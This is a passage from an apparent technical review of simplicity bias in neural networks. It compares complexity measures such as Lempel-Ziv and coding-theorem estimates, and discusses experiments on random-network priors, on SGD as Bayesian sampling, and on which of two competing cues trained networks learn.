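In the seven-bit example, the majority rule is simpler than the first-bit rule by the critical sample ratio, but more complex by Lempel-Ziv complexity, expression size, sensitivity and Python length. Every input is critical under the first-bit rule, since flipping the first bit always changes the output. Under the majority rule, inputs that end in 000 or 111 are not critical, because flipping one bit leaves the majority unchanged. The majority rule therefore scores 75 per cent and the first-bit rule 100 per cent. An experimenter who chose the critical sample ratio in advance would predict the opposite result from one who chose any of the other four measures.

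### Agreement on average and agreement on a pair

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several complexity measures to address worries about their choice of measure. They drew a hundred million settings of the weights, computed each measure for the resulting functions and found that all the measures correlated, though they differed somewhat in which regularities they detected. The graphs of probability against complexity also looked similar. This is good support for their own conclusion that the functions random networks often produce are simple, since that result is unlikely to be an accident of one compression method.

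A strong correlation between measures over thousands of functions is much weaker support for a claim about two particular cues, because the measures can still disagree about a given pair, as they do in the table. The functions in the comparison also came from random networks, so rules that networks rarely produce were largely missing. One such rule outputs 1 when the last two of five input bits are equal, which gives the string 1001 repeated eight times. Mingard and colleagues never saw it in a hundred million random networks. Its Lempel-Ziv complexity is 20 bits, the same as that of 0011 repeated eight times, which copies the fourth input bit and which they use as an example of a simple target. Expression size does separate the two, since the first needs three operations and the second needs none.

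Erturk and colleagues looked for this kind of disagreement among strings in general. Few strings are simple, so comparing random 200-bit strings reveals almost nothing about the simple ones. They instead used a search that changes one bit at a time and keeps each change only if the string's complexity stays below a set level. They ran many of these searches at different levels and exchanged strings between them, which let them collect as many simple strings as complex ones.

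On these samples, Lempel-Ziv complexity agreed well with context tree weighting, a method that predicts each bit from the bits before it. It agreed less well with LZ78, a later Lempel-Ziv algorithm that builds a dictionary in which each new phrase extends an old one by a single bit. In some pairs of measures, each gave high complexity scores to strings that the other scored low.

They also flipped one bit in each string and measured how much the score changed. For strings picked uniformly, the average change was about 3 bits for both Lempel-Ziv methods. When every level of complexity had equal weight, it was 7.8 bits for the 1976 method and 36 for LZ78. This matters for cues because a network that has learned a cue may still make a few exceptions. An exception adds about one phrase under the 1976 method, which is close to the number of bits needed to state its position, whereas under LZ78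 a single exception can make a simple rule look complex.

### Running small machines instead of compressing

Hector Zenil and colleagues instead use the coding theorem in reverse. They run a great many small programs, count how often each string x comes out, and estimate K(x) as log₂(1/P(x)). In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2014) did this with Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. There are 26,559,922,791,424 such machines with five internal states and two symbols. The team used symmetries to reduce the number they had to run, ran each of those for at most 500 steps, and recorded what the halting machines printed. If one in a thousand halting machines prints a string, that string's estimated complexity is about 10 bits.

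This coding-theorem method can detect regularities other than repetition, and it gives sensible values for strings too short to compress. Its values still depend on the choice of reference language, which here is one particular format of Turing machine. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, a paper on extending the method to longer strings, points out that compressors also depend on an arbitrary choice, because there is no reason to prefer one compression algorithm to another. Vitányi's 2020 survey distinguished problematic from viable ways of approximating K, and Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, replied that the methods complement each other in different regimes.

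The main practical limit is length. The number of machines grows so fast that tables exist only for strings of up to 13 bits and squares of 4 × 4 bits, according to *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026). A function of three input bits fits in the tables. A function of four gives 16 bits, which is too long for the string tables. One could fold it into a square, but this requires another arbitrary choice of layout.

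For anything larger there is the block decomposition method. It cuts the string into blocks, looks up each distinct block r in the table and adds a small charge for repeats:

BDM = Σ [CTM(r) + log₂(m_r)],

where CTM(r) is the coding-theorem estimate and m_r is the number of times the block occurs. This brings back the dependence on input order. Cut the seven-bit functions into blocks of 12 and ignore the eight symbols left over. The last-bit rule then consists of one block repeated ten times, the first-bit rule has three distinct blocks, and the fourth-bit rule has four. These three rules are equally probable in a random network.

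Erturk and colleagues found that the method's values for 200-bit strings range from about 30 to almost 580 bits. They also found that, in the default version, the number of strings at each complexity level oscillates as complexity rises, rather than growing steadily as one would expect. For large objects, the method adds little to block entropy, which depends only on how often each block occurs. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) notes that, with a fixed block size and table, the difference between the two measures becomes negligible relative to the number of blocks.

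Sakabe and colleagues applied it to small networks for this reason. They rounded the weights to two values, cut the weight matrices into 4 × 4 squares and found that the measure generally tracked the training error more closely than entropy did. However, their measure describes the weights, not the function the network computes. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the squares, and possibly the score, but not the function. A study of cues needs a measure that gives the same score before and after such a swap.

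### Why photographs have no natural string

All of this assumes that one can list every input. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. At eight bits per value, there are 2^24,576 possible images, far too many to write out a rule's output for each one.

The labels a rule gives to a fixed sample of photographs form a string, but photographs have no natural order as numbers do. Specifying a random order of a thousand photographs takes about 8,500 bits. Sorting them by some property favours cues related to that property. If the images are coloured shapes and all the blue ones come before the red ones, the colour rule gives long runs of identical labels, like the first bit in the Boolean example. Sorting by shape favours the shape rule instead.

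A list of labels leaves out most of what makes a visual rule simple or complex, so even a good ordering would not solve the problem. A program that applies the colour rule has to find the object and compare a few pixel values, while one that applies the shape rule has to find edges and work out how they fit together. Neither task appears in the labels. In a balanced set with equal numbers of colours and shapes, the two lists of labels are rearrangements of each other, even if the program for shape is much longer.

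Mingard and colleagues say that there is no easily calculated, network-independent measure of complexity for functions on image datasets. For images they use the critical sample ratio, which here is the share of photographs whose label changes somewhere within a small box of pixel values around the original, so it depends on the size of the box. Consider a rule that outputs 1 if the top left pixel is brighter than some threshold. Its program is about as short as a program for a visual rule can be, but if most photographs have a corner brightness near the threshold, nearly all of them will be critical. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had yet compared complexity measures on popular image datasets, so they could not reply that several measures agree there.

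A researcher who wants to compare colour with shape in photographs could write a program to read each cue and compare the programs' lengths. However, these lengths are only upper bounds on the cues' description lengths, and they depend on which image-processing functions the programming language already includes. Counting the parameters of a network trained to read each cue avoids hand-written programs, but it makes the network the reference language.

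## Experiments on the bias towards simple functions

Much of the evidence that neural networks favour simple functions comes from Ard Louis and his colleagues at the University of Oxford. In papers from 2018 to 2025, they measured the bias in random networks, checked whether it survives training, and deliberately weakened it to see the effect. Most of this work uses seven-bit functions, for which Lempel-Ziv complexity is easy to compute. The bias they found is strong, but in these experiments they never trained a network on two chosen cues and then tested which one it had learned.

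### Counting functions in random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions that their seven-bit network produced in up to ten billion random draws by how often each appeared. The frequencies closely followed a formula with no adjustable constants:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln N),

where r is the function's rank and N = 2^128 is the number of possible functions. Since ln N is about 89, the most common function should turn up in about 1.1 per cent of draws and the thousandth most common about once in 89,000 draws. Drawing the weights from a different distribution barely changed the curve.

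If the formula holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Under the same formula, however, a function outside the hundred million or so most common would appear less than once on average in ten billion draws, so most of that range is extrapolated.

To compare probability with complexity, they took a hundred million draws and excluded every function that appeared only once, since a single appearance is poor evidence of a function's probability. All the highly probable functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, as the simplicity-bias bound predicts. This is good evidence for the bound, at least among functions that random networks often produce.

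The method cannot measure the odds between most pairs of cues. A function needs a probability of around 2^(−26) to appear twice in a hundred million draws. If one cue's function has a probability of 2^(−40) and its rival's has 2^(−60), the first is about a million times as probable as the second, but neither would appear on the graph.

### Class balance

The coding-theorem argument predicts which functions a biased map will favour, but it assumes that the map is biased. Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that the map is biased for a perceptron without a threshold term. Their theorem concerns class balance, measured by the number t of inputs on which a function outputs 1. With n input bits, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n). The only condition is that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged.

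The proof separates the sizes of the weights from their signs. Take two input bits and weights of size 3 and 1. The perceptron outputs 1 when the weighted total is above zero, so it always outputs 0 on the input 00. The other outputs depend on the signs:

| Weights | Output on 01 | Output on 10 | Output on 11 | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
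| −3, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each choice of signs gives a different t. Mingard and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of inputs and almost any weight magnitudes. Since all choices of signs are equally likely, all values of t are too.

With seven inputs, each value of t therefore has probability 1/128, as stated for t = 0 and t = 64. The perceptron can express seven functions with t = 1, so their average probability is 1/896.

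The theorem makes no prediction about two cues with the same class balance, and competing cues usually have the same balance. The first-bit rule and the majority rule, for example, both output 1 on 64 inputs. Comparing such rules requires knowing the bias among functions with equal t, for which the evidence comes from sampling rather than proof. Among the functions with t = 64, the seven most common each copy one input bit, as a preference for simplicity would produce. But this bias was weaker when the weights were drawn from a uniform distribution than from a Gaussian. The odds between two balanced rules can therefore change with the weight distribution, even though the rules' description lengths do not.

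A cue can lose simply because the network cannot represent it, and this perceptron cannot represent the majority rule. The rule requires an output of 0 when only one of the last three bits is 1, so none of their three weights can be positive. But then the total cannot be positive when two of those bits are 1, and the rule requires an output of 1 in that case.

The bias also depends on how the inputs are written. If −1 replaces 0, every input has an opposite with all its signs reversed, and the perceptron gives opposite outputs for the two. Every function then has t = 64, and the bias towards unbalanced functions disappears, although translating between the two notations would add only a few characters to a program for any rule. Mingard and colleagues found that the bias returns as the network gets more layers. They also proved that, for very wide networks of ReLU units, which replace negative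 values with zero, adding layers generally strengthens the bias towards unbalanced functions. In very deep networks, the two constant functions have most of the probability.

### Training on a single target

A cue matters once a network has learned it, so experiments on random networks need to be followed by experiments on trained ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on examples from one target function at a time and measured its error, averaging over 500 random starting points and training sets. The error rose with the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the target. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent often failed to fit all the training labels, so they used a variant that trains more on the examples the network gets wrong.

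The targets came from the same network with randomly drawn weights, so even the complex targets were functions it could produce fairly easily. On truly random functions, the network did no better than a learner that picks at random among all the functions that fit the training data, and sometimes did worse.

Class balance could explain part of the link between complexity and error. A function that outputs 1 on only a few inputs has a low Lempel-Ziv score, and a network can come close to it by always outputting 0. But error still rose with complexity on the balanced targets mentioned earlier, so class balance is not the whole explanation. That test used a smaller network, with 20 units in each hidden layer, and 64 training examples drawn with replacement, about 50 of them distinct.

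Each of these runs had only one intended rule. When the network missed it, the researchers counted the errors but did not try to identify the rule it had learned instead, which would be the main result in a competing-cue experiment.

### Weakening the bias

These experiments left open whether the simplicity bias causes good performance on simple targets, since some other property of the network might produce both. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), the published version of the 2023 preprint, by changing the strength of the bias. They used ten-layer networks with 40 units per layer. Each unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. They drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ_w.

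At σ_w = 1, such a network has nearly the same bias as an ordinary ReLU network. As σ_w rises to 8, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs get increasingly unrelated outputs. In the limit of infinite depth and very large weights, all functions become equally likely.

The bias is weaker at σ_w = 8, but the team estimates that the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The average probability is only 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39), so each of the simplest functions has a probability of roughly 3 × 10^(−14). Since complex functions also vastly outnumber them, random weights at σ_w = 8 nearly always give a complex function. At σ_w = 1, the bias towards simple functions and the greater number of complex ones roughly cancel, so every level of complexity is about equally likely.

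Both networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, picked at random, until every training label was right. This was repeated from 1,000 starting points for each target. The network with the weaker bias made many more errors on simple targets, but both networks did badly on very complex ones.

At σ_w = 1, the function learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while at σ_w = 8 the learned functions were typically more complex. The first finding is the closest this work comes to testing one cue against another, because the network learned a simpler function that fitted the 64 labels more often than the rule that had generated them. But the researchers analysed the learned functions by their complexity and error, which are not enough to tell what rule a function follows.

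They then tried to predict the spread of complexities after training:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × ⟨(1 − ε)^m⟩

P(K) is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K, m is the number of training examples, and ε is the share of all inputs on which a function disagrees with the target. A function with error ε fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. A function that is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, for instance, fits 64 examples about 4 per cent of the time. The angle brackets denote an average over the five functions with the lowest error at each level of complexity. To find these, the team searched every function that differs from the target on at most five inputs, about 276 million in all, and sampled others that differ on more.

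The predictions matched the main trends for both networks across several targets and training set sizes, which is impressive for a formula that uses no information from training runs. Averaging over one function or fifty instead of five made little difference. Because the formula adds up all functions of the same complexity, it predicts how complex the learned function will be but not which rule the network will learn.

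The difference between the two networks is also hard to attribute to simplicity alone, because raising σ_w weakens both the tendency towards short descriptions and the tendency to give similar inputs the same output. A theory based on sensitivity would also predict that the network with σ_w = 8 does worse on simple targets, since most of those targets change little from one input to the next.

The choice of targets adds to the problem, because the simple ones were mostly unbalanced. To vary the complexity, the team shuffled strings with different numbers of 1s, and a shuffled string usually has low Lempel-Ziv complexity only if nearly all its symbols are the same. If a target outputs 1 on four of the 128 inputs, a network that always answers 0 is right 97 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their method favours low entropy, and in further experiments in an appendix they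 used balanced targets, which they built by repeating short random strings.

### Parity

One of those further experiments used parity, a rule with a short program but a high Lempel-Ziv score. Mingard and colleagues trained the σ_w = 1 network on the parity of five bits, using 16 of the 32 inputs. It fitted all 16 labels, but on average it got more than half of the remaining inputs wrong. A learner that picked at random from the 65,536 functions that fit the training data would have got half of them wrong on average.

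The network was therefore biased against parity. Flipping any single bit of an input changes its label, so a network that tends to give similar inputs the same output will tend to get the withheld labels wrong, which could explain the bias.

Some failures of this kind are unavoidable. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner gets half of the withheld labels right when averaged over all possible targets, so a network that beats chance on simple targets must fall below chance on others. The same trade-off appears in the prior. With four input bits there are only 65,536 functions, and the team could draw enough random weights to find functions with probabilities far below the average of 1/65,536.

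With seven bits and 100 of the 128 inputs, the network did learn parity. This makes sense because each random example eliminates about half of the remaining rules that are unrelated to parity, so hardly any simple alternative is left after 100 examples.

In a competing-cue experiment, extra data would not help the network learn parity in the same way, because the rival cue agrees with parity on every training example, however many there are. Suppose the rival is the majority of the last three bits, which has a longer Python expression than parity. Based on Python length, we would expect the network to choose parity. The five-bit result is a reason to expect the opposite, but it is only indirect evidence because the network in that experiment had no particular rival cue to choose.

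### Does gradient descent resemble random sampling?

The prior predicts what a trained network learns only if gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues made an early check of this with a target of 84 bits and training sets of 118 examples. If the examples in a set are all different, ten labels are left undetermined, so 1,024 functions fit the set.

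The researchers counted how often training found each function and compared this with an estimate of how often random weights that fit the same data would produce it. The estimate came from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide. With it, one can calculate or approximate the probabilities without sampling billions of random networks. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. However, the agreement depended on the assumed spread of the weights, and the correlation became significantly worse when the researchers lowered the standard deviation in the Gaussian process from 10 to 1.

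Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment, stopping each one when it first got every training label right. They identified each learned function by its labels on a set of test examples. They counted how often each function appeared to estimate P_SGD(f | S), the probability that training on the training set S ends at f. They compared this with P_B(f | S), the probability that random weights give f, given that they fit S.

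The two probabilities correlated closely for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, which process a sequence one item at a time. The data included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. The correlation also held for four other training algorithms related to gradient descent. Among the functions that fit the training data, P_B varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest P_B.

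This close agreement is strong evidence that the bias comes mainly from the map between weights and functions, with gradient descent playing a smaller part. The agreement would be hard to explain if gradient descent had a very different bias. But the method can measure only common outcomes. A million training runs cannot give a useful estimate of a function's probability if training finds that function once in a billion runs, so direct comparisons cover only a small part of those hundreds of orders of magnitude.

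Mingard and colleagues' comparisons would also miss any function that random weights often produce but training never finds. For networks trained with mean squared error as the error measure, they compared the probabilities only of functions that both training and random sampling had found. For networks trained with cross-entropy instead, they started from the functions that training had found and estimated how likely random weights were to produce them.

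They also report smaller differences between training algorithms. The probability that Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, found a given function depended on the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each training step. Adjusting the learning rate could compensate for a change in batch size. Such effects could determine which of two cues a network uses when their functions have nearly the same prior probability.

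Another difficulty is the reliance on infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained networks and Gaussian processes performed similarly, but also a 2020 paper by Wenzel and colleagues that found larger differences when it approximated random sampling in networks of finite width. The 2025 paper adds a check on seven-bit functions, using a network 16,384 units wide, with only the last layer trained, to approximate the Gaussian process. The complexities of the functions this wide network learned closely matched those from ordinary trained networks with 64 units per layer.

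However, freezing all the earlier layers prevents feature learning, in which a network changes its hidden layers to represent useful properties of the input. According to the 2025 paper, feature learning is likely to be important for performance on large datasets. It could also affect which cues a network relies on. For example, a network that develops units that detect colour early in training may come to rely on colour for reasons that the prior does not capture.

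### Image data

The image experiments support the same tendency with less direct measurements. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network 250 times, and each resulting network gave one of two labels to each of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. There are 2^1000 possible sets of labels, too many to estimate their probabilities by counting repeats, so they used a Gaussian process instead. The more probable sets had lower critical sample ratios, a measure of complexity.

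The experiment shows that random convolutional networks favour functions whose outputs are stable under small changes. It does not show whether those functions also have short programs, because the researchers did not measure Lempel-Ziv complexity or any other description length for the images. They also did not label the images by colour, shape or any other cue that a person might choose.

They also compared correct labels with partly random ones, using training sets of 10,000 images. The probability P(S) that random weights reproduce all the training labels fell by many orders of magnitude as they randomised more labels. A theorem from statistics, called a PAC-Bayes bound, turns this probability into a limit on the expected error ε:

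−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The theorem assumes that the learner picks each function that fits the data with a probability proportional to its prior probability. For handwritten digits sorted into two classes, the limit for a convolutional network was 13.4 per cent and the actual error was 2.3 per cent. Working backwards, a limit of 13.4 per cent corresponds to a P(S) of roughly 10^(−620). This is far larger than the average probability of a set of 10,000 labels, which is 2^(−10,000), or about 10^(−3010).

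The bound helps explain why networks generalise, but not which cue they use. It limits the error on new images from the same source as the training images, and every competing cue fits those images equally well.

Mingard and colleagues later repeated the experiment with images, again weakening the bias. They trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Larger initial weights and more layers led to more errors, and larger weights also made random networks produce functions with higher critical sample ratios. When they replaced a quarter or half of the digit labels with random ones, the advantage of the more biased network shrank, as it had for complex seven-bit targets. They could not calculate the likelihood term for images because the systems were too large, so they rely on the resemblance to the seven-bit results.

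### Two cues among 2^64 functions

With 64 of the 128 labels withheld, 2^64 functions fit the training data, and the network learns one of them. The seven-bit experiments therefore involve competition in a sense, but almost none of the competing functions is a rule that anyone would call a cue. The results also group functions by complexity, so an increase in the number of learned functions that score 28 bits could come from the fourth-bit rule or from any other function with the same score.

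Because the training inputs are chosen at random, most rival cues also fail to fit the training labels. Suppose the target is the first-bit rule and we want to test whether a network would learn the majority rule instead. The two rules agree on 64 inputs, so the majority rule fits all the training labels only if the training set consists of exactly those 64. A random choice of 64 inputs picks them about once in 2.4 × 10^37 attempts, so a competing-cue experiment has to choose that training set deliberately.

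Even then, the choice would be hard to interpret, because the majority rule is not only more complex but also depends on more input bits and has a higher sensitivity. If networks usually learned the first-bit rule, the cause could be a bias towards short descriptions, few inputs or low sensitivity. Valle Pérez and colleagues ruled out class balance as an alternative explanation by holding it fixed, but they compared many targets of differing complexity and did not match pairs of rules on their other properties.

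Two of the five-bit targets in the 2023 appendix are closer to a matched pair. One copies the fourth bit, and the other outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal. Both output 1 on half of the inputs, and Mingard and colleagues used 16 training examples for each. The σ_w = 1 network learned the first rule but generalised poorly on the second.

Lempel-Ziv complexity cannot explain this difference, since the two scores are equal. Program length might, because `x[3]` is shorter than `x[3]==x[4]`, and so might sensitivity, which is 1 for the first rule and 2 for the second. The researchers trained the network on each target separately, so we also do not know which rule it would have learned from examples that fitted both.

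## Competing-cue experiments that used other measures, and why

The studies in this section trained networks on several cues at once and then checked which one the networks had learned. They ranked the cues by the shape of the boundary between classes or by how easily a network learns them, and none computed a description length. Some of their results fit the description-length explanation, but a few are hard to reconcile with it.

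### Counting the pieces of a boundary

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data in which every coordinate is a cue. In a linear cue, one class has positive values and the other has negative values, so a single threshold separates them. In a five-band cue, the two classes alternate along five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. They measure a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces in a boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that cue alone.

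One dataset had 50 coordinates, one linear and the other 49 with five bands each, and any one of them predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling a cue's values across the test examples breaks its link to the label, which shows whether a trained network uses that cue. Shuffling the linear cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 together had no effect. Networks trained without the linear cue reached 100 per cent accuracy with the banded ones, so they were able to learn them. Networks also relied on a noisy linear cue that was 95 per cent predictive over seven-band cues that were always right.

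A cue with more pieces has a longer description when the program lists each threshold. If the bands are evenly spaced, the program can instead multiply the coordinate by a constant, round down and check whether the result is odd, so the programs for five and seven bands differ by only one digit. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one five-band cue and 49 seven-band cues, and the networks used only the five-band cue. Description length predicts this preference if the programming language has only comparisons, but not if it has rounding and remainders.

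They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The data had a linear cue, a three-band cue and many coordinates of pure noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the linear cue were larger than those on the three-band cue by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of coordinates, and the three-band weights had barely moved from their starting values. A likely reason is that one class sits at −1 and 1 on the three-band coordinate and the other at 0. If −1 and 1 are equally common, both classes have the same average, so that coordinate provides almost no signal in the first steps of training. This explanation depends on the course of training and doesn't involve the length of either rule.

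The best-known part of the study uses images with a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, in one half and a photograph of a car or a truck in the other. Either half is enough to determine the label. Four standard convolutional networks reached 100 per cent accuracy from the digits alone and ignored the vehicles. However, Shah and colleagues did not count linear pieces for the digits or the vehicles. They treat the digits as the simple cue by analogy with their artificial data. The two cues were also not quite equal in practice, because a network trained on the vehicles alone reached only 95.4 per cent accuracy.

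Researchers still use these images, with other definitions of "simple". Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, defines a simple solution as one with low rank, meaning that its weight matrices act along few independent directions. After training a small network, he recorded the three strongest directions in each weight matrix, trained a fresh network that could not use them, and repeated this many times. In the first rounds, swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong and swapping the vehicles had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60 per cent of images. A network can therefore learn about vehicles from the same data once the directions it would otherwise use are blocked. However, the rank of a network's weights does not give a description length for either rule.

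### Measuring what a network finds easy

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how well a linear classifier could recover an image's shape, texture and colour from the hidden-layer activity of untrained networks. They generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen then trained two kinds of convolutional network on images in which two of the properties always went together. Colour dominated shape, and shape dominated texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The dominated property was sometimes harder to recover after training than before.

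The image experiment measured what the hidden layers contained, not which label a network gave when the cues disagreed. This evidence about cue choice is indirect, because a network can carry information about shape without using it. A second experiment tested the outputs, using rows of 32 bits as inputs. The first half of each row contained an easy cue, which a single layer can detect, and the second half contained a harder one, which requires an exclusive or. The networks relied more on the easy cue even when it was right 80 per cent of the time and the harder one 90 per cent.

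The prior P(f) and how easily a feature can be decoded from an untrained network are both properties of networks with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen's results therefore support one claim in the argument from priors, that a random network's properties predict those of the trained one. They do not test the argument's other claim, that random networks favour rules with short descriptions. Colour may be easy to decode because it has a short program, or because convolution and averaging happen to preserve it.

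Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, used training time as their measure. Their images had 30 × 30 black or white pixels and contained two cues to one of three classes: how widely a scatter of pixels spread over the image, and how many of three small symbols were plus signs rather than crosses. Networks trained on one cue at a time needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the scatter and 849 to learn the symbols. Networks trained on both got 96 per cent right when only the scatter was present and 33 per cent, which is chance, when only the symbols were. Because Wolnitza and Dellen define a cue's complexity as the number of training steps it takes to learn, their finding concerns training speed rather than description length. They found that a network learns the faster cue first, after which learning the other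 would do little to improve its performance in training.

In *trained* networks, there is the further possibility that a feature becomes simple because the network uses it. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scored each feature z by

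complexity = 1 − (average over layers ℓ of I_V(layer ℓ → z)),

where I_V, called V-information, is the information about z that a restricted family of decoders can extract, in this case linear ones. A feature that is readable from the early layers onwards gets a low score. Detectors for sky and straight lines were simple, and those for whiskers and insect legs were complex.

A rule can have a short description but almost no V-information. Fel and colleagues give the example of an encrypted image, which contains the same Shannon information as the original but is almost unusable to a decoder without the key. A program can undo the encryption with a fixed routine and a short key, so encryption lengthens a rule's description by only a constant but reduces its V-information to almost nothing.

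At the end of training, the simpler features contributed more to the network's decisions, a pattern that was absent after the first pass through the data. In between, the most important features had moved to earlier layers, which made them simpler by this measure. Some of the final correlation may therefore exist because important features became simpler. The features also differed in how well they predicted the labels, and no experiment put them in competition, so the study describes a bias in a working network but does not establish what determines the choice between two equally good cues.

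### Making one cue stronger

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a cue's predictiveness from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract and use it. In their artificial data the input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are the values of the two cues, w₁ and w₂ are fixed random directions, and the amplifications α₁ and α₂ set how strongly each cue shows. The sign of either z predicts the label. When both cues were right 90 per cent of the time, networks leaned towards the more amplified one. With an amplification 64 times greater, they over-relied on it even when it was right only 85 per cent of the time. Since a good classifier would use both cues to some extent, the team measured reliance against that of the statistically best classifier.

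The stronger cue has the shorter rule here. Because it is 64 times stronger, it dominates nearly all of the 100 numbers, so a program can usually read it from the sign of a single one. To read the weaker cue, a program has to combine at least two numbers so that the stronger cue cancels out, with a coefficient accurate to about one part in 64. An experimenter who compared only the obvious programs, "measure x along w and take the sign" for each cue, would miss this difference. Those programs are equally long and do not contain α, so the result would look like a clear case against description length.

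Linear networks are a better argument against description length. They can express both rules, and the lengths of the rules do not depend on which network learns them. Yet Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks and a clear one as soon as they added a single nonlinear hidden layer. More layers increased it. For very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units they derived, using several approximations, that the direction of the bias is the sign of

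(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂),

where a is a cue's amplification and μ rises with its predictiveness. A positive sign means a bias towards the more amplified cue. If the cues are equally predictive, the expression is positive whenever the amplifications differ. With a₁ = 2, μ₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 and μ₂ = 3 it is negative, because the weaker cue is so much more predictive. For linear networks the corresponding bias is exactly zero.

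The team repeated the experiment with images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each object was a cue. A standard convolutional network relied more on the larger object, sometimes even when that object's colour was the less predictive cue. In photographs of birds, networks used the background more than its predictiveness justified, and they recognised the bird better when the background had its colour removed or was partly covered. A program that finds the circle and checks its colour is the same length whatever the circle's size, but a larger circle may allow a shortcut such as "take the most common colour".

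### Parities of controlled length

Paren's parity experiments come closest to having a description length, because you can calculate one from the design. In a parity cue of d bits, a random half of the bits are the hidden positions that determine the label. For d = 6, 8, 10 and 12, there are 20, 70, 252 and 924 ways to choose that half. In a code that has parity as a basic operation and numbers these choices, the rules take 4.3, 6.1, 8.0 and 9.9 bits. Paren measures availability by d itself, treating longer cues as less available, which ranks the cues in the same order as description length.

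The two-cue experiment fixed one cue at 8 bits and 85 per cent predictiveness. The other cue had 6 to 12 bits and was 50 to 100 per cent predictive, in steps of ten, so the two were never equally predictive. With 80,000 or more training examples, both the plain networks and the Transformers used the more predictive cue in every setting. Under the two-part code, a 12-bit cue that is right 90 per cent of the time takes 3.7 bits more to state than the fixed cue but saves 0.14 bits per label, so it should give the shorter total description after about 26 examples.

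The mismatch is clearer in another experiment, which had five weak cues of 2, 4 or 6 bits, each right 60 per cent of the time, and one strong cue of up to 14 bits that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted nearly all the training labels but struggled to use the strong cue once it had 10 bits or more. When the weak cues had only 2 bits, the networks failed only once the strong cue had 14. Stating a 10-bit parity takes 8 bits in the code above, and using it would save at least 0.85 bits on each label, or about 6,800 bits in all. Even a code with only ANDs and ORs, which needs 79 operations for this rule, could state it in under 1,000 bits, so an ideal compressor would choose the strong cue in either code.

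The networks missed the parity rule because it is hard to find by small improvements. The values at all but one of the hidden positions are unrelated to the label, so a nearly correct rule predicts no better than guessing. The result shows that a network can fail to learn a rule with a short description within the usual amount of training. It does not settle what happens when cues are equally predictive, because these were not.

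### Why these studies did not compute a description length

The researchers' aims partly explain why they used other measures. Shah and colleagues say they wanted to reconcile networks' good results on familiar data with their failures elsewhere, and Hermann and colleagues wanted to know why some features become shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues had already proposed that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. A digit next to a truck is a good pair of cues for studying these questions, since hardly anyone would dispute which is simpler. But some researchers did have the theory of priors in mind. Hermann and Lampinen cite Valle Pérez and colleagues' work on random networks and write that their own results "help ground these theoretical predictions", though they did not measure the complexity of either function.

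Images also lack an agreed code for measuring description length. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) is the published paper that comes closest to stating this reason. It says that earlier experiments used partly artificial images because features had no general and rigorous definition. Fel and colleagues add that measures of the complexity of a network's function are hard to make tractable. It is a safe inference that these problems kept researchers from computing description lengths for photographs. The inference fails for the 32-bit inputs, the bands and the parities, because their rules all fit in a line or two of program code.

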